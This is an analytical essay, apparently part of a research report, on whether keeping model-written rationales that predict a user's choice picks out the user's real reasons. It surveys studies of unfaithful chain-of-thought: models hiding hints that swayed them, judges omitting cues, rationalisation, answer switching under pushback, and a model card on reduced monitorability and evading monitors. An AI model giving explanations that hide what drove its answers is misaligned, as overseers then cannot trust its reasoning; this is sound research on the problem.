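Reaching 89% against the better rival requires 25 choices, more than most users in these datasets have supplied, and the rationale must predict every one correctly. A true rationale with 90% accuracy would do that only 7% of the time. Comparing how many choices each rationale predicts correctly would be a better test than requiring a perfect record, but it would still take many choices.

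In the last column, more choices cannot show which reason is the true one, because both reasons always predict the same choice, as when the short replies are always the ones with sources. Even a small share of rationales that name such a rival reason limits how sure we can be that a successful rationale is true. Suppose 30% of rationales are true, 60% predict at chance and 10% name a rival reason. More data will rule out the ones that predict at chance, but the share of true rationales among those left cannot rise above 75%, because true rationales outnumber rivals by three to one. Raising this limit requires choices where the two reasons predict different replies, such as a long reply with a source against a short one without.

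### Sampling until something passes

The discussion so far assumes one rationale per choice, but in practice a model often gets many attempts. If ten rationales each pick between two options at random, the chance that at least one predicts the choice correctly is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. Finding one that does is then almost no evidence that the model understood the choice.

Correct answers can also be lucky guesses when models take math exams. A common score, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts gives the right answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, looked for lucky guesses behind such scores. They stopped a chain of thought at various points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In a sound solution, this success rate should climb as the model makes progress.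 In some correct solutions, it stayed near zero until the very end and then jumped. When the researchers inspected these solutions, nearly all turned out to be guesses. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the pattern appeared in 20% of the correct solutions from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none from Qwen3-32B. The small model therefore often reached the right answer by luck, even though these answers are far harder to guess than a person's preference.

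Repeated attempts don't change the 44% if every choice is equally easy to explain, but usually some are harder than others. Suppose the model states the real reason 60% of the time for half the choices and never for the other half, perhaps because it can't generate the kinds of reasons those users had. The overall share is still 30%, and with one attempt per choice, 44% of the rationales that pass are true. The filter also removes half of the choices the model can't explain. If the model instead gets up to ten attempts per choice and we keep the first rationale that passes, nearly every choice ends up with a rationale, including nearly all of those the model can't explain, and the true share falls to 36.5%.

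Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, propose a partial remedy. They have a model attempt each question many times, and from the results they estimate the probability that its true success rate is better than guessing. When this probability is low, they give the model's correct answers less weight in training, because those answers are more likely to come with spurious reasoning. On three sets of mathematics questions with four to six options, another language model judged 46% to 90% of randomly drawn rationales that led to the right answer to be sound, depending on the questions and the model that answered them.

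Their check is less useful for questions with two options. By their formula, a model that gets a five-option question right in 18 of 32 attempts is almost certainly doing better than guessing. With two options, the same result leaves a 24% chance that the model is doing no better than guessing. Even a model that reliably predicts a user's choice may be wrong about the reason for it, though it is harder to imagine a model reliably solving an arithmetic problem with the wrong reasoning.

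Choosing the best of several candidates by their scores on a handful of held-out pairs has a similar weakness. A candidate that guesses at random gets at least four of five pairs right 19% of the time. With ten such candidates guessing independently, the best one gets at least four right 87.5% of the time and scores 83% on average, although its real accuracy is 50%. Ryan and colleagues choose among ten trials this way for SynthesizeMe, often with five validation pairs or fewer. Their trials aren't independent because they draw on the same training pairs, so the inflation is smaller than in this calculation, but a high score on so few pairs is still weak evidence of accuracy.

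Selecting the rationale with the most correct predictions can still help find the true one. For example, ten rationales might be scored on five pairs, with ties broken at random. If the true one is 90% accurate, the other nine predict at chance, and their errors are independent, the true one is selected about 64% of the time, compared with 10% if the choice were random. If the other nine are each 80% accurate instead, the true one is selected only 18% of the time.

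### Noisy choices

The filter counts the recorded choice as correct, but people click the wrong button, choose in a hurry and change their minds. Suppose one recorded choice in five goes against the user's usual tastes. A rationale that describes those tastes correctly then predicts 74% of the recorded choices instead of 90% ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$), while rationales that only guess still predict 50%. One correct prediction therefore raises the share of true rationales from 30% to 39%, instead of to 44%.

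The larger problem is that the filter discards most of the true rationales. With the noise, only 22% of them predict all five choices correctly, compared with 59% without it. Allowing one miss would keep 61% of the true rationales, but it would also let more false ones through, and the true share of those that pass would drop from 75% to 58%.

When the user misclicked, using the filter is worse than not filtering, because any rationale that passes by crediting the recorded reply with some merit passes by luck. A model that understands the user well will probably predict the other reply and fail, while one that guesses will pass half the time.

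### How much any filter can add

A simple identity covers all of these cases. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive it for a different kind of faithfulness, but it holds for any property and any filter. The share of survivors that state the real reason is $E[FC]/E[C]$, where $E[FC]$ is the share of all rationales that both state the real reason and predict correctly, and $E[C]$ is the share that predict correctly. The covariance of $F$ and $C$ is $E[FC] - E[F]E[C]$, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Rearranging gives

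$$P(F=1 \mid C=1) = P(F=1) + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

In the original example, the covariance is $0.27 - 0.30 \times 0.62 = 0.084$. Dividing by 0.62 gives 0.135, and adding the starting share of 0.30 gives 0.435, which rounds to the same 44% as before. The covariance also equals $p(1-p)(a-b)$, so the filter raises the true share when true rationales predict better than false ones, leaves it unchanged when they predict equally well, and lowers it when they predict worse.

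Pan and Pan studied whether a model's chain of thought is faithful to the model, and how the result changes when researchers measure this only on questions the model got right. They gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems built from chains of operations, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model gave the new correct answer ($A = 1$). It did so on 50.7% of all the problems, and on 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly ($C = 1$). This gap of 7.4 points equals $\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)/P(C=1)$. Of the 1,000 problems, 507 had $A = 1$, 515 had $C = 1$ and 299 had both, so the covariance is $0.299 - 0.507 \times 0.515 = 0.038$, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. The gap was positive for all four models that made mistakes, though for two of them it was small enough to be chance.

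The 7.4-point gap does not measure how often rationales state people's reasons. It is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness to the model, because the test is close to a check of whether the model can solve a second version of the same problem, and a model that is good at arithmetic will tend to get both right. But the experiment does show how selection can raise a score without picking out better reasoning on any given problem. The model did better on easier problems both before and after the change, and differences in the number of operations that could be edited accounted for 42.8% of the gap.

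The same could easily happen with preferences. Suppose half the choices are easy and half are hard. For the easy choices, 50% of the rationales are true and 90% pass the filter. For the hard ones, 10% are true and 50% pass. In both groups, true and false rationales are equally likely to pass, so the filter does not separate them for any one choice. Yet the overall share of true rationales rises from 30% to 36%, because more of the rationales that pass come from easy choices. A researcher who saw only the overall improvement might wrongly conclude that the filter had found better explanations.

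The identity also implies that a filter which rejects very little can't add much. For example, in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict the next item in an Amazon customer's history. GPT-5.4 wrote five rationales for each history, and a smaller model scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the item that actually came next. They dropped a training instance only if none of its five rationales raised this probability, which happened for 2.4% of the instances in video games, 3.2% in office products and 2.4% in industrial supplies.

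For video games, 94% of all rationales passed the filter. If 30% of all rationales had stated the customers' real reasons, rejecting the other 6% would have raised that share to only 32%, even if every rejected rationale was false. The filter also barely improved prediction. The system put the right item among its top ten suggestions 10.5% of the time when it trained on the first passing rationale, and 10.4% of the time when it trained on a random one. Training on the highest-scoring of the five rationales raised this to 11.5%, and nearly doubled how often the top suggestion was right, from 2.5% to 4.4%. The scores therefore contained information useful for prediction that the pass-or-fail rule discarded. But nobody asked the customers why they had bought anything, so these results don't show whether higher-scoring rationales were more likely to state their real reasons.

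### Filtering again and again

There is still a good case for the filter despite these numbers, because a small advantage can grow if a developer repeatedly retrains the model on the rationales that pass the filter. If each new model reproduced exactly the mix that passed in the previous round, the share of true rationales in the running example would rise from 30% to 44%, then to 58%, 71%, 82% and 89%.

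*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The proof uses the same three quantities: the share of attempts with sound reasoning, how often sound reasoning gives the right answer ($\alpha$) and how often unsound reasoning does ($\beta$). If $\alpha > \beta$, rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more likely, even though nobody checks the reasoning. The paper's experiments support this for mathematics. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the trained model produced a sound solution more often than the original model did, for any number of attempts up to 1,024.

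However, training did not remove the unsound reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. They also acknowledge that $\alpha > \beta$ can fail, because a model may have a wrong bias that happens to give right answers, which training will then reinforce. The process also needs a model that already does better than chance. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get their training loop to work with GPT-2, even on arithmetic.

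In mathematics, it is very safe to assume that valid derivations reach the right answer more often than flawed ones ($\alpha > \beta$), because a complete and valid derivation always does. A person's real reason doesn't guarantee a correct prediction in this way. If a user picked a reply because it spelled "colour" their way, a model that considered this reason might doubt that anyone would care and predict the other reply. A false rationale about clarity or helpfulness could predict the choice better, because it draws on what most people like. If such false rationales predicted correctly 95% of the time and the true reasons 90%, five rounds of filtering and retraining would lower the share of true reasons from 30% to 25%.

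### Right answers from wrong steps

Lucky correct answers are common when there are only two options, but they also occur when answers are harder to guess. *GRACE*, by Pham, Le and Luu (2026), collects model-written reasoning about passages of text, in which human annotators marked each step as supported or unsupported by the passage. Some of the questions come from logic exams, and others require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Among the chains of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (47.3% for the logic questions and 51.6% for the Wikipedia ones).

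That is almost exactly the 50% assumed for wrong rationales in the running example, but the two aren't equivalent. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which three automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe model reasoning in general. The chains also averaged four or five steps, and one bad step may not have affected the answer, but a lucky rationale gets none of the person's reasons right. Finally, *GRACE* measures faithfulness to a text that annotators can read, whereas they can't read a user's reasons.

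Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied competition mathematics, where a random guess would almost never succeed. They took a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers and had annotators examine correct answers with unsound solutions. They sorted the faults into six kinds. Sometimes the model tested a rule on a few cases and declared it universal, and the rule happened to be true. Sometimes two errors cancelled out or a numerical coincidence gave the right answer, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4. In 21 of the 131 cases they counted, the model wrote down the correct result with no derivation after some confused or failed work, which they call a miracle step.

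To find out where these results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with the other faults. They think the model had probably memorised many of the answers from its training data, though they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational. Stronger models also gave right answers with unsound solutions. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right by unsound means, the share of right answers with unsound solutions ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These questions were unusually prone to such errors, and both models date from 2025, so the rates don't show how often current models do this.

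The miracle steps show why counting the possible answers isn't enough to estimate $b$. The model could reach the right AIME answer without relying on its written work, so that work could go wrong without changing the result. If its only alternative to sound reasoning had been a guess, which succeeds once in a thousand tries, then by the earlier table a right answer would have made sound reasoning almost certain. A model that predicts preferences can also be right without relying on the reasons it writes, because it has learned from its training data what people generally like. If that knowledge is enough to favour reply A, the model can predict A correctly whether it cites brevity, the source or the tone.

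## Whether the explanation produced the model's prediction

Premise 2 is that the rationale produced the prediction. If the model would have predicted the same reply whatever rationale it wrote, the outcome filter can't separate true rationales from false ones.

We can calculate how much the filter loses when premise 2 holds only some of the time. In the running example, true rationales predict correctly 90% of the time and the rest 50%, but only if the model follows what it writes. Suppose it does so in a share $\lambda$ of cases, regardless of whether the rationale is true, and otherwise relies on a habit that is right 70% of the time. The two success rates become

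$$a_\lambda = 0.9\lambda + 0.7(1-\lambda), \qquad b_\lambda = 0.5\lambda + 0.7(1-\lambda)$$

When the model always follows its rationale, the filter raises the share of true rationales from 30% to 44%, as before. When the model follows it half the time, the success rates are 80% for true rationales and 60% for false ones, and the share rises only to 36%. When the model never follows it, both rates are 70% and the share stays at 30%.

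Premise 2 is slightly stronger than the argument needs. A model might settle on A because of its source before writing anything, then write that the source will decide the person's choice. The text came too late to affect the prediction, but it names the consideration that did, so a correct prediction still counts in its favour. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is established, and they note that such reasoning can still be faithful. Researchers therefore plant hints to test whether the text names what influenced the model, and edit the text to test whether the text itself influences the model.

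### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, when they showed that a suggested answer from a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) gives a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it. Another language model, the grader, then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

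Young reports that when Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's own results for twelve open-weight models were higher, at 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, the grading was more generous, and the model itself may have changed. The rates do depend heavily on the grading. A second procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three models, put the overall rate for the same cases at 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B at 98.9% instead of 68.3%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but under either procedure models often left out something that had changed their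 answer.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but in only 28.6% of the answers they then gave the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A researcher who collects the explanation at the end of a response will therefore miss more than one who collects the thinking before it, which is what Zhang and colleagues use to reconstruct raters' reasoning.

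All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, but the outcome filter keeps explanations that led to right predictions. Models could acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same is true when models predict preferences, the explanations that pass the filter are especially likely to omit the cue that led the model to the right prediction.

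### Hints in judgments between two replies

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a test much closer to predicting a person's choice. They had six models pick the better of two responses and give a reason. They labelled one response as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed GPT-4o's rate of picking the first response by 30 percentage points on factual answers to questions from a Reddit forum, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in these tests.

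Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B did better on the factual answers, mentioning the dates 46% and 57% of the time. On creative writing, these rates fell to 0% and 5%, although the labels still shifted the verdicts by about 30 points. Explanations may also omit such influences in preference data, where many choices are matters of taste too.

However, the models in this experiment are now old, and the output format listed the chosen response before the reason. A model that follows this order chooses before it writes any justification, so the reason can't have produced the choice. SynthesizeMe asks for the reasoning first, so the reasoning could at least affect the prediction. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a related problem, in which cues about verbosity and confidence changed both the verdicts and the rationales of model judges, although the summaries they were judging stayed the same.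 A judge influenced by an irrelevant cue can nearly always cite some merit in the text instead.

More recent models have similar trouble when the cue is a user's own preference. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. They then counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, in cases where the answer followed the user's leaning.

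All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the leaning. Each of the eleven models that Gema and colleagues checked could identify the leaning more than 80% of the time, so the drop was not simply a failure to understand the material. A model similarly has to infer a user's tastes from past choices. But the comparison isn't exact, because a prompt that asks what this user would prefer makes the user's tastes the topic. The model's explanation will almost certainly include those tastes, but it may omit which feature of the past choices the model relied on.

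### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so success with them may not carry over to ordinary prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on hinted questions but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, detected unfaithful reasoning without using hints. They asked models questions such as whether one place is south of another, then asked separately with the places reversed, so that one correct answer was yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, but this time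 its explanation was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. In other cases, models cited different release dates for the same film to justify giving the same answer to both questions.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 leading models of the time 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on that kind of question. By this strict standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

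These rates are much lower than the hint tests would suggest, partly because the method catches only habits strong enough to make a model contradict itself. It would not flag a model that ignored its reasoning but answered both versions of a question correctly. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls, so its reasoning could be mistaken but faithful. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

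The same check would work on preference pairs if the model sees replies A and B in both orders. If it always predicts that the person will choose whichever reply comes first, and its explanation is A's brevity in one order and B's warmth in the other, then neither reason produced its predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues look for causes more generally, by editing prompts and sampling 30 responses to each version. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once. They also tested whether three kinds of interpretability tool, which read the model's internal activity, could replace these experiments. None of the tools helped another model predict which edits would matter any better than reading the transcript alone. For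 now, anyone who wants to know what produced a prediction will probably have to change the input and see whether the prediction changes.

### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

Researchers can edit a model's reasoning to test whether the text affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut off a chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences as after ten, the last eight probably didn't affect the answer.

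Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, replace the reasoning instead. They first record a model's normal output. Then they run the same question again but start the model's reasoning with a plausible, flawed argument for a different conclusion, and let the model continue. Write $o$ for the normal output and $o'$ for the output after the planted argument. The model counts as faithful on that question when

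$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o,o') = 1$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the model explains why it changed its conclusion. $\kappa$ is 1 if the planted argument changes the conclusion the model reaches in its further reasoning or in its answer.

Across twelve open-weight models and 7,186 questions, 49.7% of the outputs that Han and colleagues could evaluate were unfaithful by this definition. Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument. A model might start from this flawed argument and then give the right answer without mentioning the flaw, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

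The definition counts a model as unfaithful even if it points out the planted flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed and $\kappa$ is therefore 0. Most people would consider that response exemplary reasoning. Failures of $\kappa$ were less common than inconsistencies, but the 49.7% still shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary reasoning that is fake.

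Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.09 between models' accuracy and faithfulness (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), after controlling for differences between models and between tasks. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness. However, this correlation is based on average scores, whereas the outcome filter selects individual outputs. A model's correct outputs could still be more faithful than its incorrect ones on the same task. Pan and Pan found a modest difference of this kind in arithmetic.

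Reinforcement learning may also weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its answer. Han and colleagues compared two small models trained on written examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The further training lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They point out that such training mainly rewards correct answers and proper formatting, so, like the outcome filter, it doesn't check whether the text led to the answer. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common. Both findings can be true, because a model can write a valid derivation and still get its answer some other way.

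A model's reasoning sometimes reaches one answer while the model gives another. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had users push back repeatedly on a model's correct answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer on general-knowledge questions, its reasoning still reached the correct one about half the time. In one case, the reasoning ended with "The answer is C" and the model answered D. With thinking turned off, the share fell to about 13%. This failure should be rarer when a model predicts a user's choice, because nobody pushes back on the prediction, but an outcome filter that checks only the final prediction wouldn't detect it.

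### Tasks that require written reasoning

The main reply to these results is that they come from tasks where the model had an easier way to answer. Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. A model doesn't need a chain of thought to copy a professor's answer. But if a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the steps must help produce the answer.

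*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a model can settle on an answer before its written reasoning reveals it. The researchers used three methods to try to determine a model's final answer at many points in its chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity; they interrupted the model and made it answer; and they had another model read the text so far and report whether the first had reached an answer. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. The gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond,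 so it shrank on the harder test but didn't disappear.

Other results fit this pattern:

- In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe applied before the reasoning began identified the answers to logic puzzles about five or seven objects 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove the model needed to write the reasoning.
- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether individual steps are necessary. They were for OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports 91–93% genuine reasoning on grade-school mathematics but 40% on deciding whether a review is positive or negative.
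- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model decides to use a tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, they could read the decision from the model's internal activity before it wrote a word of reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

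Predicting a preference seems closer to judging a review or deciding whether to search than to solving a long logic puzzle. The model probably favors one of the two replies as soon as it has read them. Written reasoning isn't required to predict these choices, since reward models do it by outputting a score with no explanation. Ryan and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3.3 70B, and it predicted 71.5% of choices on Chatbot Arena (±5.1 points), compared with 62.0% (±4.0) for the original model when it reasoned with the help of SynthesizeMe. The reward model had learned from thousands of other choices in the same collections, so this doesn't show that the original model could do as well without either that training or reasoning.

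A model can also predict well without any information about the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 68.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices from the prompt and the two replies alone, and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues think the model may have been trained on this public data. If so, some of its correct predictions may come from memory rather than from the reasons it wrote.

Reasoning is more likely to affect the prediction when a model has to combine several facts about one person. Suppose a user has preferred long replies about cooking and short ones about politics, and now asks about food subsidies. General knowledge of what people like won't help much, and the model may need to work out which preference applies. In the first round of SynthesizeMe, the model has no information about the user, so it has no such facts to combine.

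A model that doesn't need its written reasoning to make a prediction may still follow it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, models were faithful on 70% of legal decisions but only 28% of mathematics problems and 24% of coding problems. They think this is because legal questions allow several defensible arguments, so a model can follow a planted argument without running into a contradiction. Preferences also allow several defensible arguments, so a model that has just argued well for B's warmth may well predict B, even if it would have predicted A without writing anything. This is the strongest argument for premise 2 in preference prediction, though none of these experiments tested it on individual users' choices.

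More capable models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to reach their MMLU answers earlier in the reasoning. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI adds that its concern about Astra evading monitors rests largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. Those tests don't show how faithful Astra's ordinary reasoning is.

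### What the personas and examples contributed

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe's personas and worked examples separately and together. The table gives the percentage of choices that two of their models predicted correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Information about the user | 70B model, Chatbot Arena | 70B model, PRISM | 8B model, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 54.35 ± 1.24 | 53.70 ± 4.05 |
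| Persona | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 53.84 ± 1.25 | 57.39 ± 4.05 |
| Persona, using the prompt optimised on the 70B model | – | – | 59.15 ± 4.14 |
| Examples | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 57.76 ± 1.25 | 55.11 ± 4.05 |
| Persona and examples | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 56.99 ± 1.25 | 57.92 ± 4.05 |

There is no sign that the persona helped the 70B model. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 3 points lower with the persona alone than with no information, and on PRISM it was half a point lower. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Adding the persona to the examples didn't help either. The persona may still have changed individual predictions, making some right and others wrong. But if it doesn't make predictions more accurate overall, a correct prediction is no reason to believe the persona's description of the user.

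The 8B model did better with personas. The best ones, which it wrote using a prompt optimised on the larger model, raised accuracy by 5.5 points. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain, but the text probably did affect the predictions. It's less clear that the description of the particular user caused the gain. Any persona might have helped a small model by making it compare the replies more carefully. Ryan and colleagues could check this by giving the model each user's persona when it predicts someone else's choices. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not depend on the persona describing the right person.

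Examples raised the 70B model's accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, where the intervals don't overlap. Each example includes the prompt, the two replies, the user's choice and the reasoning that passed the outcome filter, so the model might have learned from the choices, the reasoning or both. Ryan and colleagues didn't test examples with the reasoning removed, or the same examples with different reasoning that led to the same choices, such as a rationale about brevity in place of one about sources. If accuracy stayed at about 62% in both tests, the gain would have come from the choices, and the better predictions wouldn't be evidence that the rationales that passed the filter were true.

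## How often explanations that predict correctly match the reasons people gave

Some datasets record people's stated reasons along with their choices. Researchers can use these to count how many of the rationales that led a model to a correct prediction give the same reasons as the person. Several groups have done this with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which contains more than 40,000 human judgments between pairs of model replies, along with the annotators' written explanations of their preferences. The subjects include science, programming and multilingual tasks.

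### Correct predictions with different reasons

Wang and colleagues had models judge pairs of replies from HelpSteer3 and compared the models' rationales with the annotators'. In one of their examples, two replies explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly picked reply A and wrote that both replies were accurate but A was better organised. The annotator wrote that B contained historical errors. The outcome filter would keep the model's rationale, even though it contradicts the annotator's.

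Another model does the comparing. In the version that Wang and colleagues settled on, it picks out the key arguments in each critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same reply. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's arguments that match a human one, and recall, $R$, is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The overall score combines the two:

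$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Wang and colleagues found that 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct predictions came with flawed critiques. The figure was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7B version of RM-R1, a model specialised in judging replies. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the rate was extremely low for every model.

The percentages appear to be shares of the correct predictions, since the paper describes them that way and writes the quantity as $P(\text{process}=0 \mid \text{outcome}=1)$. If they were shares of all predictions, the rates among the correct ones would be higher, at about 32%, 42% and 68%.

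The contrast with mathematics is real but probably smaller than it looks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the two tasks differently. It checked whether each mathematics solution was valid, but whether each critique in the preference task resembled what particular people had written. A sound reason for preferring A would therefore fail if it was unusual, whereas an unusual proof could still pass if it was sound.

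These results also give a rough estimate of how often a wrong rationale predicts the choice, which earlier calculations had to assume. Wang and colleagues report that wrong predictions almost always came with flawed critiques. If we treat that as always, and combine the rates above with each model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, we get:

| Model | Correct predictions | Critiques that match, before the filter | Critiques that match, after the filter | Non-matching critiques that still predict correctly |
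|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 61% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 53% | 66% | 58% |
| RM-R1 7B | 65% | 36% | 56% | 45% |

The last column is close to 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss. The filter raises the share of matching critiques here by 13 to 20 percentage points, but it lets through about half of the critiques that don't match.

These results don't show how often the filter discards critiques that name the annotator's reason but misjudge which reply satisfies it. Arguments match only if they take the same side, and a model that wrongly predicts B will mostly argue for B, so the matching would mark such a critique as flawed. This is largely why so few wrong predictions came with a good critique, and therefore why the filter also seems to discard very few good ones.

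### How many of the annotators' reasons a model finds

A model may give one of the annotators' reasons and miss the rest. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how completely models recover these reasons. GPT-5 first split the annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, three to seven per pair and 4.37 on average. Each tested model then gave its five most important reasons and a verdict for each pair. Another model scored how fully each of the tested model's reasons expressed each human point, from 0 for a missing or vague point to 1 for a complete match.

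Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for human point $i$ and model reason $j$. A matching $\pi$ pairs points with reasons and uses each at most once, so that a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for several points. For each pair of replies, the best matching gives a total:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Write $T_k$ for this total on pair $k$, and $n_k$ for the number of human points on that pair's list. Rationale consistency is the average of $T_k/n_k$ over all $N$ pairs:

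$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{T_1}{n_1} + \frac{T_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{T_N}{n_N}\right)$$

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit 100". Annotators preferred reply B. The list drawn from their comments had four points:

- Reply A never mentions the name Tips.
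- Reply A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements.
- Reply A's advertisements run over 100 characters.
- Reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, correctly predicted that the person would choose B. The explanation from o3-mini was that B labels its advertisements as under 100 characters, uses emoji and separates the versions clearly. None of these was among the person's four stated reasons, so it scored 0. The larger model, o3, scored 0.75 because its explanation included three of the four: A broke the length limit, A omitted the name, and B lacked the "in advance" wording. It left out only the hashtags.

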